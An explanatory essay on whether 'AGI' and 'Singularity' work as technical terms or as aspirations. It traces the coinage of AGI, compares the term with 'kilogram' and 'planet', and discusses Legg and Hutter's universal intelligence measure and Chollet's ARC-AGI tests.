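# "AGI" and "Singularity": technical terms or aspirations?

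## What would make "AGI" or "Singularity" a technical term

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks, usually at about human level. The simplest definition, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, is a machine that equals or surpasses humans in intelligence. "General" distinguishes it from AI that does one job, such as a chess program. Researchers and companies dispute the exact criterion. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while other definitions require the mental range of an educated adult or the ability to learn unfamiliar tasks quickly. AGI is easily confused with two related terms. "General-purpose AI", in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, means any AI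 that can perform a wide variety of tasks; this definition involves no comparison with humans, and such systems already exist. "Superintelligence" means AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all domains.

The Singularity is a hypothesised period or point at which technological change, usually driven by AI, becomes too fast to control or predict. The name comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite or otherwise stops behaving normally. The best-known description is by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who called it "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules" in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He expected the cause to be a greater-than-human intelligence, which could create even more intelligent successors in even less time.

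Both words appear in research papers and contracts, where readers expect technical vocabulary. A word is a technical term when trained users share a criterion for it, so that given the same facts they apply it to the same things. Any remaining disagreement is about the facts. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) contrasts two disputes about a painting. Two people who dispute whether it was done in oils or tempera will both assume that they mean the same thing by "oils". If they dispute whether it is a work of art, they may well disagree about what "work of art" means, and analyzing the pigment won't settle that.

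### Criterion, mechanism and goal

"Kilogram" is about as technical as a term can be. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) defines it by giving the Planck constant, a basic quantity of quantum physics, the exact value 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds (BIPM, *SI unit*). The definition prescribes no experiment, but BIPM's companion document, *Mise en pratique for the definition of the kilogram in the SI* (2021), describes two independent procedures for putting it into practice.

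The first uses a Kibble balance. An operator runs a current *I* through a coil of wire of length *l* in a magnetic field *B* until the force on the coil balances the weight of the object, so that *mg* = *IBl*. The operator then moves the coil through the same field at speed *v* and measures the voltage this induces, *U* = *vBl*. Combining the equations eliminates *Bl* and gives *mgv* = *IU*. Everything in this equation except the mass *m* can be measured, the electrical quantities by way of the Planck constant. The second procedure finds the mass of a nearly perfect silicon sphere by working out how many atoms it contains. Either method can determine a mass to within a few parts in a hundred million, and the two should agree. The BIPM's two documents together amount to an operational definition, which is a definition that states a procedure for deciding whether a word applies.

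"Natural selection" names a causal mechanism: organisms vary, offspring inherit some of the variation, and the inherited variants that leave more offspring become more common. No instrument measures natural selection the way a balance measures mass, but biologists can tell from this description what to look for and what would rule selection out. For example, selection cannot spread a trait that offspring do not inherit.

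A term is aspirational when it names a goal whose exact content its users leave open. "A cure for cancer" is an example. Everybody understands the phrase, but it doesn't specify whether one treatment must work on all the diseases we call cancer, or whether a daily pill that holds a tumour in check for forty years would count. Donors and researchers can get on without settling these questions. Arseny Moskvichev, a machine learning engineer interviewed in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025), concluded that because AGI is so poorly defined, there is no roadmap to it and no reliable way to recognise it. He seems right about recognising it, but the claim that there is no roadmap is too strong, since cancer researchers have made plenty of progress by working on narrower targets that they could define.

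### How "planet" got a definition

A vague word can still be useful as a technical term, and it can become more exact over time. "Planet" did both. It originally meant "wanderer", a light that moved across the sky, and for a long time astronomers needed little more than a list of planets. From 1992 onwards, they found many bodies orbiting beyond Neptune, and Pluto began to look like one of them. They then found 2003 UB313, which they took to be larger than Pluto, so if Pluto was a planet, it seemed that 2003 UB313 should be one too. IMCCE's *Planet*, an encyclopedia entry from the French institute for celestial mechanics, traces the argument over what counts as a planet to that discovery.

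The International Astronomical Union (IAU), astronomy's world body, asked 19 planetary scientists to define "planet" in 2005, but they could not agree, as the AAS Division for Planetary Sciences (2006) recounted. A second committee, which included historians and journalists, proposed that a planet is anything that orbits a star and is massive enough for its gravity to pull it into a near-sphere. Under that draft, which the IAU (2006) put before its members in Prague, the Solar System would have had 12 planets. The resolution that members adopted, which the IAU (2006) announced on 24 August, kept the requirements of an orbit around the Sun and a nearly round shape, but added that a planet must have "cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit". The added requirement excluded Pluto and left eight planets.

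The definition that astronomers voted for is still vague about how thoroughly a planet must have cleared its orbit. In a 2015 update to the web page *What makes a planet?* (2006), the astronomer Jean-Luc Margot complained that the definition is "neither quantitative nor general" and proposed a measurable test, that a planet's mass must exceed the mass needed to dominate its orbital zone. All eight planets pass. The vague clause and the exact test therefore pick out the same bodies in the Solar System, and astronomers can live with the vague one. Vagueness does little harm to a word if the cases people care about are far from borderline.

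Current AI systems may lie right on the boundary of "AGI". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test a typical claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against six families of definition. One family, which considers only performance, supported the claim. Three did not, one could not decide without evidence that AI was replacing workers, and the last rejected the yes-or-no question. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so the exact tally carries little weight, but as with Pluto, the verdict depends on the definition. The paper's remedy is what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication, which means replacing a loose term with a more precise one built for a stated purpose, rather than asking what the loose term really means. Astronomers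 did this for "planet" in Prague, but they had a union whose vote most of them would accept, and no such body exists for the people who use "AGI".

### Words that evidence alone cannot settle

Gallie's paper gives a reason to doubt that a vote could settle the meaning of some words. Gallie calls a concept essentially contested if its proper use inevitably involves endless dispute about its proper use. The paper illustrates this with an invented championship in a game like skittles, with no points or judges, where the champions are whoever plays the game best. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, and each team's supporters call it the true champions. A brilliant match may win over a wavering supporter, perhaps for good reasons, but it will not end the argument, because the two camps weigh speed and direction differently.

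Gallie set out the conditions that produce this situation:

- The word credits someone or something with a valued achievement, so it praises as well as describes.
- The achievement has several parts, and users may rank the parts differently.
- What counts as the achievement can shift with circumstances, in ways nobody can lay down in advance.
- Each side knows that others contest its use, and uses the word against theirs.

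"Democracy" was one of Gallie's real examples. Some people use it to mean above all the power to vote a government out, others equal access to office, and others constant participation. Unlike disputes over the meaning of "democracy", most disputes between rival scientific hypotheses are eventually settled, Gallie observed, because scientists share methods for choosing between them.

AGI meets most of these conditions. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that intelligence is a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, and that AGI inherits this. Defining AGI by economically valuable work ranks paid work above other kinds, and leaving out physical tasks ranks mental work above manual work. The criterion has also shifted with circumstances. According to Science News, definitions that once included making coffee or fixing a car narrowed, as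 robotics lagged, to what a person can do at a computer, and then to the economically valuable part of that.

Gallie also required that all sides acknowledge a common exemplar, an original achievement that each claims to carry on. Without one, the word is merely confused, because people are using it for several different things. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI has such an exemplar. The obvious candidate is the human mind, but a person who prizes the mind's economic output and a person who prizes its speed of learning may be admiring two different things. If so, the sensible course is to use separate words and drop the quarrel. If they are admiring the same thing, they will continue to disagree even with separate words.

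"Singularity" fits Gallie's account less well because the word does not imply an achievement worth praising. Some later users have hoped for a Singularity, but Vinge listed human extinction among its possible results.

### Words that let different groups cooperate

People can work together even when they disagree about meaning. In *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (1989), the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer wrote, "Consensus is not necessary for cooperation". They studied how a natural history museum at Berkeley operated between 1907 and 1939. The people involved shared no theory and had different aims. The director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted data for theories of evolution and ecology, while the founding patron, Annie Alexander, wanted to preserve a record of Californian wildlife. Amateur collectors liked camping and collecting, trappers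 wanted money, and the university had a duty to serve the state.

These people shared boundary objects, which were loose enough for each group to adapt to its own needs but stable enough for all of them to recognise. "California" was one. The collectors' maps showed trails and campsites and the biologists' maps showed abstract "life zones", but both had the same outline. "Species" was another, an idealised description that matched no single specimen but that both amateurs and professionals could use. The groups could work with such loose ideas because Grinnell also imposed strict rules for labelling specimens and recording where and when a collector caught each animal.

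In *This is Not a Boundary Object* (2010), Star complained that later writers had focused on flexible interpretation and neglected this second half of the idea. According to the online essay *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects*, Star argued that boundary objects arise where groups with different interests share a specific task. *How does HCI Understand Human Autonomy and Agency?* (2023), a review of research on human–computer interaction, mentions that the word "resilience" in sustainability studies failed to coordinate the groups using it because their understandings did not overlap in important ways. To be a boundary object, "AGI" would have to help engineers, investors and legislators do some particular piece of work together, and their all using the word is not enough.

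### Three questions to ask of each use

For "AGI" to be a technical term, people who disagree about AGI would need a definition that they can all apply with the same result and that they all accept as the meaning of the word. "Kilogram" meets both conditions. A private definition of AGI with a scoring procedure attached might meet only the first. Meeting both would not end every disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, found that differing definitions explain some of the disagreement over when AGI will arrive, but that people with the same definition and the same data still reach very different conclusions. With a shared definition, people can tell which part of their dispute is about the world rather than the meaning of the word.

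A term can name an outcome or a mechanism. Outcomes can be tested, and some researchers prefer them for that reason. A team at Google DeepMind defined AGI by what a system can do and left out how it does it because, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues report, the inner processes are harder to turn into a test. Naming a mechanism gives researchers steps they can check before the outcome occurs. Vinge quotes an argument of this kind that I. J. Good made in the 1960s. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. One can question a step in this argument, for instance by asking whether each round of improvement gets harder than the last. "A point where our models must be discarded" describes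 an outcome without giving any steps to check. That outcome also depends partly on the observer, since two forecasters with different models could place it decades apart.

Using the word "AGI" may help a speaker attract money, recruit staff, frighten a regulator or show which camp they belong to. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that AGI is little more than "a very good marketing slogan", and *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) quotes a similar verdict from AI Now, a research institute, that it is "purely a marketing term". *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) makes the more specific charge that interested parties project utopias or catastrophes onto AGI to support their calls for power and resources. These uses don't by themselves show that the word lacks a criterion, since shopkeepers also use "kilogram" to sell flour.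 The suspicion that a word is only marketing is stronger when speakers keep benefiting from it although nobody can say how to apply it.

The same word can be technical in one setting and aspirational in another. Researchers running a clinical trial can count patients as cured if they have no sign of disease after a fixed number of years, while the charity that funds the trial promises "a cure for cancer". OpenAI's charter ties AGI to economically valuable work, which somebody could at least try to measure. But in a 2024 interview quoted in Scientific American, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, and predicted that he and the interviewer would probably not agree on even the year it arrived.

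## How a small group of researchers named AGI

### Gubrud's definition

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper about war, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). Mark Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, prepared it for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Most of the paper concerns assemblers, hypothetical machines that would build things, including copies of themselves, molecule by molecule. A country could double its arsenal each time its assemblers copied themselves, so a rival that started one round late would have half as many weapons. Gubrud thought AI could set off a similar arms race without assemblers. The supply of people limits how many weapons a country can design, build and use, and people get tired, make mistakes and resist being sent to war. Computers had not removed that limit because none was "a general replacement for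 the human brain".

Gubrud's definition follows from this worry. It describes advanced AGI as systems at least as complex and as fast as a human brain, which can acquire general knowledge, reason with it and take a person's place in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". They need not resemble a brain or be conscious. Gubrud's examples include running a mine, flying a plane and planning a battle. Apart from the clause about complexity and speed, this is close to an operational definition, since one could pick a job in a factory or an army and test whether the machine can do it.

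The same paper discusses Vinge's Singularity. Gubrud compared approaching it to falling towards a black hole, where gravity pulls harder on the near side of a body than on the far side and can tear the body apart. In the same way, technical progress that ran faster in some countries than in others could break up the political order, even if no Singularity ever came.

### A title for a book

Gubrud's phrase did not catch on. Around 2002 Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who had run an AI company in New York, was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on attempts to build machines with broad, human-like abilities. Their working title was "Real AI". Goertzel worried that it would annoy people, because it implied that everyone else's AI was fake. He also did some narrower AI work himself, such as applying machine learning to genetic data. He emailed friends to ask for a better title.

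In a 2020 interview, the AI Podcast's *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*, Goertzel recalled that the group had considered "broad AI", "wide AI" and "general AI". Pei Wang, a researcher who had worked for Goertzel, wanted "general artificial intelligence", which follows Chinese word order, but the others expected Americans to read "GAI" as "gay". The group also considered "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel (2011) gave two reasons for rejecting it. Its opposite, "weak AI", seemed an insult to the makers of programs such as Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion, and philosophers were already using "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines can have minds.

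Goertzel credited the term "artificial general intelligence" to Shane Legg, another former employee. Legg later co-founded the AI company DeepMind and devised a mathematical measure of intelligence with Marcus Hutter. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg says he suggested putting "general" in the name because they wanted generality. Goertzel thought the phrase lacked pizazz but liked its echo of the "g factor", the general mental ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

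The participants don't quite agree on who proposed the term "AGI". By 2020 Goertzel was no longer sure whether it was Legg or Peter Voss, who also wrote a chapter for the book. Voss said on an Intel podcast that the three of them had settled on it together. They were recalling events from many years earlier, and Goertzel also misdates the book to 2005, although its copyright page says 2007. More importantly, no one in these accounts proposed a definition along with the name. Legg now thinks not defining the term was perhaps a mistake.

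None of them knew about Gubrud. Goertzel learned of the 1997 paper only some years after choosing the title. He met Gubrud in 2009, at a conference that by then had "AGI" in its name.

### Why they wanted a new word

Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, wrote that the research they had collected had never had a name, and that "in this book we christen it". They distinguished it from purely theoretical work on the nature of intelligence and, above all, from "narrow AI", meaning programs that play chess, diagnose diseases or drive cars. Most AI research was narrow. The founders of AI in the 1950s had wanted thinking machines, but in the 1970s and 1980s most of the field turned to specialised problems it was more likely to solve. According to Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction updated ever since, many AGI researchers regard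 AGI as simply the original AI, with a "G" added because others had taken over the old label.

AI's original aim had become embarrassing. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the book's opening chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel complained that people treated it like an attempt to build a perpetual motion machine. Legg said on *DeepMind: The Podcast* (2022) that the idea had been "lunatic fringe" ten or twelve years earlier. Colleagues would roll their eyes and walk away when he raised it, though some later applied for jobs at DeepMind. At the first AGI workshop, Goertzel found that many researchers had similar ambitions, and in some cases projects, that they kept quiet to protect their reputations.

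A dry, technical-sounding name made the subject easier to bring up and would also help raise money. In an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, then head of an AI safety institute, Goertzel said that "frankly, a main goal" had been to make it easier to attract funds and volunteers for his own projects (Muehlhauser 2013, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*). People who call AGI a marketing term can therefore cite Goertzel, who popularized it. But he also wanted to encourage approaches other than his own, and little money was available at first. He and a colleague paid for the first workshop themselves.

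### What the 2007 definition asked for

Goertzel and Pennachin admitted that general intelligence was "not a fully well-defined term", though they thought its qualitative meaning was clear. Loosely speaking, they meant AI systems that have "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", can solve many kinds of complex problems in many settings, and can learn to solve kinds they were not originally designed to solve.

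Later definitions mostly drop the requirement of self-understanding. OpenAI's charter specifies "highly autonomous" systems, which keeps some of the self-control, but a machine that outperformed people at most paid work would qualify even if it didn't understand its own workings. Legg's current definition of "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive things people can typically do, doesn't mention self-understanding either. In 2007, Pennachin and Goertzel wrote of a program with "its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions", and they used the self-understanding requirement to judge real projects. They thought SOAR, a long-running attempt to model human cognition in general, fell short partly because its makers had not built it to have real autonomy or self-understanding. They called it a "disembodied problem-solving tool". Many people would say the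 same of a chatbot today, but that wouldn't disqualify it under a definition that considers only performance.

The preface also does not use humans as the standard for AGI. It objects to the phrase "human-level intelligence", which was becoming more common at mainstream workshops, because people are good at some tasks and bad at others, and because an AGI might work quite unlike a human mind. The definition therefore depends on "a reasonable degree" and "a variety", and neither has a threshold. The opening chapter partly restores the human standard by listing five abilities that an AGI should have if it is to roughly emulate human intelligence. The first is to solve problems without restriction to one domain, "in the same sense that a human can".

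Gubrud's definition is closer to most current ones than the 2007 volume's is, because it is based on what a machine can do in a person's place and does not require consciousness. Legg has noted that it resembles his own definition, though he did not know of Gubrud's paper when he suggested the name AGI.

### From a workshop to company charters

Bruce Klein, a futurist whose main interest was human immortality, pushed Goertzel into organising. Goertzel persuaded him that AGI could solve the biology of ageing, and Klein set out to find investors. He had little success, and decided that they would first have to raise the profile of AGI in general. The two held a free workshop for about 40 researchers in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006. The first full conference followed in Memphis in 2008, and it has been held every year since. The group launched a journal in 2009 and founded a society.

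Goertzel kept the conferences neutral about method. The book had already mixed logic, evolved neural circuits and mathematical theories of ideal agents, and its editors predicted that many of their contributors would be "significantly wrong on significant points". Goertzel told Muehlhauser that earlier discussions of human-level AI had tended to tie the problem to one approach, whereas he wanted to separate the goal from the approach. This neutrality helped recruitment, but it also left the community without a common theory that might have supplied a definition.

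The word spread beyond the conferences. In *The ethics of artificial intelligence* (2014), a handbook chapter, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky cited the 2007 volume and called AGI "the emerging term of art" for "real" AI, the phrase Goertzel had discarded as a title. A term of art is a technical term, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky had observed specialists settling on a word, which they can do without settling on a criterion.

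Legg took the word to DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, another of its founders, gave a talk in San Francisco in August 2010 on approaches to building AGI. According to a profile on the website of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, he paused just before the word, as though he had only then realised he was stating the ambition aloud. Legg, who was less hesitant, told TIME that he would often talk to people about how soon AGI might come in order to "see how they react to it", since many found the idea "completely bonkers" and he valued those who could think about it calmly. When DeepMind merged with Google's other main AI laboratory in 2023, Legg became "chief AGI scientist". By then OpenAI had also adopted the word, in a charter that METR, which evaluates AI models, dates to April 2018.

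### A shared aim without a shared test

The founders agreed on an aim, and they agreed that some systems, such as chess programs, were not AGI however well they performed. But they did not agree on what would count as success, which became a practical problem when some of them tried to plan a route to AGI.

In October 2009 a group met in Knoxville, Tennessee, to draw up a roadmap. Adams, Arel and ten colleagues, including Goertzel, reported in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012) that they began without an agreed starting point or "a commonly agreed upon target result". They borrowed a target from Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI, who had argued in his 2005 article *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* that if machines really reached the human level, they could do most of the tasks that people do for pay.

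Nilsson's employment test is easy to apply, because one can go down a list of jobs and count those that machines can do. Human-level AI would make most paid work automatable, but so could thousands of separate programs, each designed for one job. Nilsson knew this and argued instead for "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any of the jobs, as a person can. A count of jobs therefore cannot by itself distinguish general AI from a large collection of narrow AI, which was the distinction Goertzel and the others had wanted a word for.

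Adams and colleagues partly made up for this with a list of requirements, adapted from earlier work by John Laird and Robert Wray. One is that a new task should not require reprogramming the system. This is probably the best criterion of generality that the early AGI researchers produced. Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, fails it because moving Watson to insurance or call-centre work would have taken substantial reprogramming. Adams and colleagues warned, however, that their requirements were only a starting point, and that each school of AGI research would probably write a different list.

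Researchers still differ over what "general" means, and Wang distinguishes several readings. If an AGI must solve every problem that humans can solve, large language models look like the right path. If it must solve every problem that a computer could in principle solve, the model is AIXI, a mathematical agent that Hutter devised and that no computer can run. Wang's own system, NARS, fits a third reading, in which an AGI only has to be able to try any problem that one can represent to it. Some people who hold these views have attended the same conference for years, but they might never agree that a given machine was AGI.

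In their introduction to the collection *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), Wang and Goertzel were untroubled by the lack of an agreed definition and treated the precise definition of AGI as part of the field's subject matter. That is reasonable for the name of a field, since biologists study life without an agreed definition of it. Legg says he had a field of study in mind when he suggested the name. People online then began to ask when AGI would arrive, and the word came to mean a kind of machine, which, as he says, does need a definition.

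The change came earlier than Legg's account suggests. The 2007 preface already uses "AGI" for both a field and the systems it hoped to build. The volume comes closest to a test in its opening chapter, which treats passing the Turing test, in which a program must imitate a human in a typed conversation, as sufficient for AGI but not necessary. This is hard to reconcile with the preface's definition, since a program might imitate a person convincingly without the self-understanding that the definition requires. In the preface, Goertzel and Pennachin also relayed serious forecasts of when AGI would arrive, ranging from five or ten years to centuries, without recording what any of the forecasters would have counted as success.

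## Formal measures of general intelligence: Legg and Hutter, and Chollet's ARC-AGI tests

Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI without defining it, published an exact formula for intelligence in the same year as the book that took the name as its title. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) condenses well-known expert definitions of human intelligence into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." It then expresses each part of that sentence mathematically.

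Legg and Hutter define an agent as anything that receives signals and chooses actions, such as a program, a dog or a person pressing keys, and an environment as whatever responds to those actions. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is correct. The player is the agent, and the environment is everything that tosses the coins and pays out. The agent isn't told the goal. It receives a reward signal, like a treat given to a dog in training, and has to work out how to earn more reward. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head. If they are biased, a good agent would eventually notice and change its guess.

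An agent's universal intelligence is a weighted sum of how well it does in every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, and Υ (upsilon) is its score.
- μ (mu) is an environment. The sum Σ runs over all computable environments, meaning those that a computer program could simulate, provided that the total reward they pay never exceeds 1. They may involve chance.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
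- K(μ) is the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program that produces the environment. A trillion zeros in a row have a low K because a short loop prints them, while a long random string usually has no program much shorter than itself.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra digit of program.

There are infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter could not weight them all equally. They gave simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its next value is 58, which would be a wrong answer on an IQ test. Legg and Hutter concluded that using Occam's razor is part of being intelligent, and they chose the weights so that agents that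 use it do better on average.

Legg and Hutter could rank some simple agents without calculating their scores. An agent that acts at random ranks near the bottom. Deep Blue also ranks very low, because it plays one complicated game superbly and is useless at everything else. A crude program that keeps a table of which action has produced the most reward after each observation ranks above Deep Blue, since it can pick up some regularity in almost any environment. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, ranks highest. It considers every computable environment, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. The difference between general and narrow AI, which Goertzel and Pennachin had described in words, follows from Legg and Hutter's equation.

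### How the choice of language changes the ranking

K depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter refer to a "reference machine", an abstract computer that runs the programs, but choosing a machine amounts to choosing a language. A calculation that takes one command in a language designed for statistics might take fifty lines in another. An example with unrealistically short programs shows how the choice of language can change the scores of two agents, A and B.

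| Environment | A's expected reward | B's expected reward | K in language 1 | K in language 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2 | 5 |
| Maze | 0.2 | 0.9 | 3 | 3 |
| Card game | 0.2 | 0.9 | 5 | 2 |

In language 1 the weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A scores 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.2 × 1/8 + 0.2 × 1/32, which is 0.256, and agent B scores 0.216. A is ahead despite doing badly in two of the three environments, because the coin game has a short program and therefore a large weight. Language 2 has a built-in command for card games but none for coins, so the coin game and the card game swap weights. B now scores 0.347 and A scores 0.103, although neither the agents nor the games have changed.

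Legg and Hutter knew about this problem and pointed out that a change of language can lengthen programs by at most a fixed amount, because one can always put a translator from the old language in front of the old program. They expected the translator to be short for reasonable machines. This guarantee is enough when K is used to study very long strings, where a fixed extra length hardly matters. It is less reassuring here, because environments with short programs dominate the score, and a fixed extra length matters most for them. A translator of only 20 binary digits could change a weight by a factor of about a million.

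Leike and Hutter (2015) later proved, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, that AIXI, the supposedly perfect agent, can come as close as one likes to the minimum score if it plans with one reference machine and is tested with another. They also proved that, with a suitable reference machine, any computable agent can come as close as one likes to the maximum, even one that presses the same button for ever. The formula allows even an absurd language designed to favour the button-presser. Its shortest program could produce an environment that gives full reward for pressing that button for ever and nothing for anything else, while every other program would have to start with a long string of padding.

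Legg and Hutter rejected a standard method of weighing early rewards against later ones because it requires someone to choose a number, and they wanted a single definition of intelligence rather than a range of them. Their definition still requires someone to choose a reference machine.

Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, blames a deeper mistake called "computational dualism". Descartes thought that the pineal gland connected the mind to the body, and Bennett argues that AI researchers have replaced the gland with an abstract computer. They treat intelligence as a property of software. But success also depends on the hardware that turns the software's output into behaviour and on the world in which somebody judges the result, so a claim about the software alone is pointless. Bennett would compare whole systems instead, and call one more adaptable than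 another if it completes every task the other does and some that the other doesn't. This avoids having to choose weights, but it can't rank two systems when each can do something the other can't, as with A and B.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for defining intelligence. Without it, Legg and Hutter would need another reason to give simpler environments more weight, whichever language they used to measure simplicity.

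### A definition that nobody can compute

Even if people agreed on a language, they could not calculate an agent's score, because no program can find K for every environment. To be sure that a program is the shortest, they would have to know what every shorter program eventually produces. Some of those programs run forever, and there is no general way to tell which.

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a test, and they compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity. Nobody can check for every regularity, so in practice they test for many particular kinds. If they defined randomness as passing those tests, somebody could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all, and it would count as random. Legg and Hutter would rather keep an ideal definition of intelligence and improve the tests for it.

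This is a good reply, and people have built tests that approximate the ideal. Leonid Levin's measure of complexity, Kt, takes account of a program's running time as well as its length, which makes it computable. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test uses Kt to grade letter puzzles like those in IQ tests. The sequence "a, d, g, j", which continues with m, has complexity 9. The sequence "a, a, z, c, y, e, x", which continues with g, has complexity 12 because it interleaves two simpler sequences. People have taken the C-Test, and Legg and Hutter found the results intuitively reasonable. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) describes a later test by Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe that generates interactive environments and suits agents of very different speeds and abilities. Bennett also accepts that working approximations exist.

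Anyone building such a test must still choose a language for generating the environments. The C-Test reduces the effect of this choice by using only questions with one clearly simplest answer. For the general case, Legg and Hutter suggested allowing only simple reference machines, and they expected that switching between these would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. That seems right, since an agent that does well almost everywhere will score highly under most sensible weightings. The choice is more of a problem for agents that are good at some things and poor at others, which are the agents people most want to compare.

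The formula also has no threshold for AGI. Its scale runs from agents that do worse than chance up to AIXI, and Legg and Hutter did not know where humans would fall on it. Much of the human brain specialises in processing human senses, so they wondered whether people would do much better than some existing learning algorithms. Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) mentions a proposal to fix one point on the scale by choosing weights that give a random agent a score of 1/2. Finding where humans fall would require experiments. Legg's later definition of "minimal AGI" does not use the formula.

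### Intelligence as efficient learning

Legg and Hutter judged an agent by its results, regardless of how it got them. They were willing to call a huge look-up table of ready-made answers intelligent if it did well in enough environments. They also thought the definition of intelligence should not include efficient use of resources. A rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

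The AI researcher François Chollet disagreed with both points. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system uses its prior knowledge and experience to gain skill at unfamiliar tasks. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with built-in knowledge or enormous amounts of practice. By this definition, someone who plays chess well after a month has shown more intelligence than someone who took ten years to reach the same level.

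In outline, Chollet's formula takes how far a system had to generalise to reach a given skill, divides this by its prior knowledge plus its experience, and averages the result over a chosen range of tasks. A look-up table would score almost nothing because its answers are all prior knowledge. The measure partly overlaps with Legg and Hutter's, since a slow learner also loses reward under their formula. Both measures also depend on the length of programs, so Bennett raises the same objection to Chollet's about the choice of machine.

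In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, one speaker likes Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. That doubt seems fair, because we also call people intelligent for what they can do with things they learned long ago.

Chollet measured general AI against human intelligence, which Legg and Hutter had avoided doing. A fair comparison requires that people and machines start from similar knowledge, so Chollet designed the test to require only what psychologists call Core Knowledge. This is the small set of ideas that humans seem to have from birth or soon after, including object persistence, simple counting and basic geometry.

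### The ARC puzzles

Chollet called the test ARC, for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and it later became ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same rule turns one grid into the other, for instance "fill in any area that a green line encloses". The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule, as Vakde notes in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, so memorising old solutions helps little. People find the puzzles easy. Two people who tried the private set of the original version scored 97% and 98%, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

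ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests and awards prizes for solving them, has added two more versions. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format, but its puzzles are harder to solve by brute-force computing, which had worked on ARC-AGI-1. At least two untrained members of the public solved each puzzle. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player must find out what the controls do by trying them, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to achieve it. The score depends partly on the number of actions used, and ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public for comparison.

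AI systems improved quickly on all three versions. The table compares early scores with the best scores ARC Prize had listed by late November 2026. The 33% score comes from ARC Prize (2024), and the launch score for ARC-AGI-3 comes from the news site The Decoder.

| Version | Early score | Best score by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 33%, at the start of the 2024 competition | 98.5% |
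| ARC-AGI-2 | 24%, best entry in the 2025 competition | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | under 1%, every leading model in March 2026 | 100% |

The early figures for versions 1 and 2 come from competition entries, which must run offline on limited hardware, while the November figures come from the big companies' models. The competition entries have since nearly caught up. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner on ARC-AGI-2 scored 91.25% this year, against 24.03% last year.

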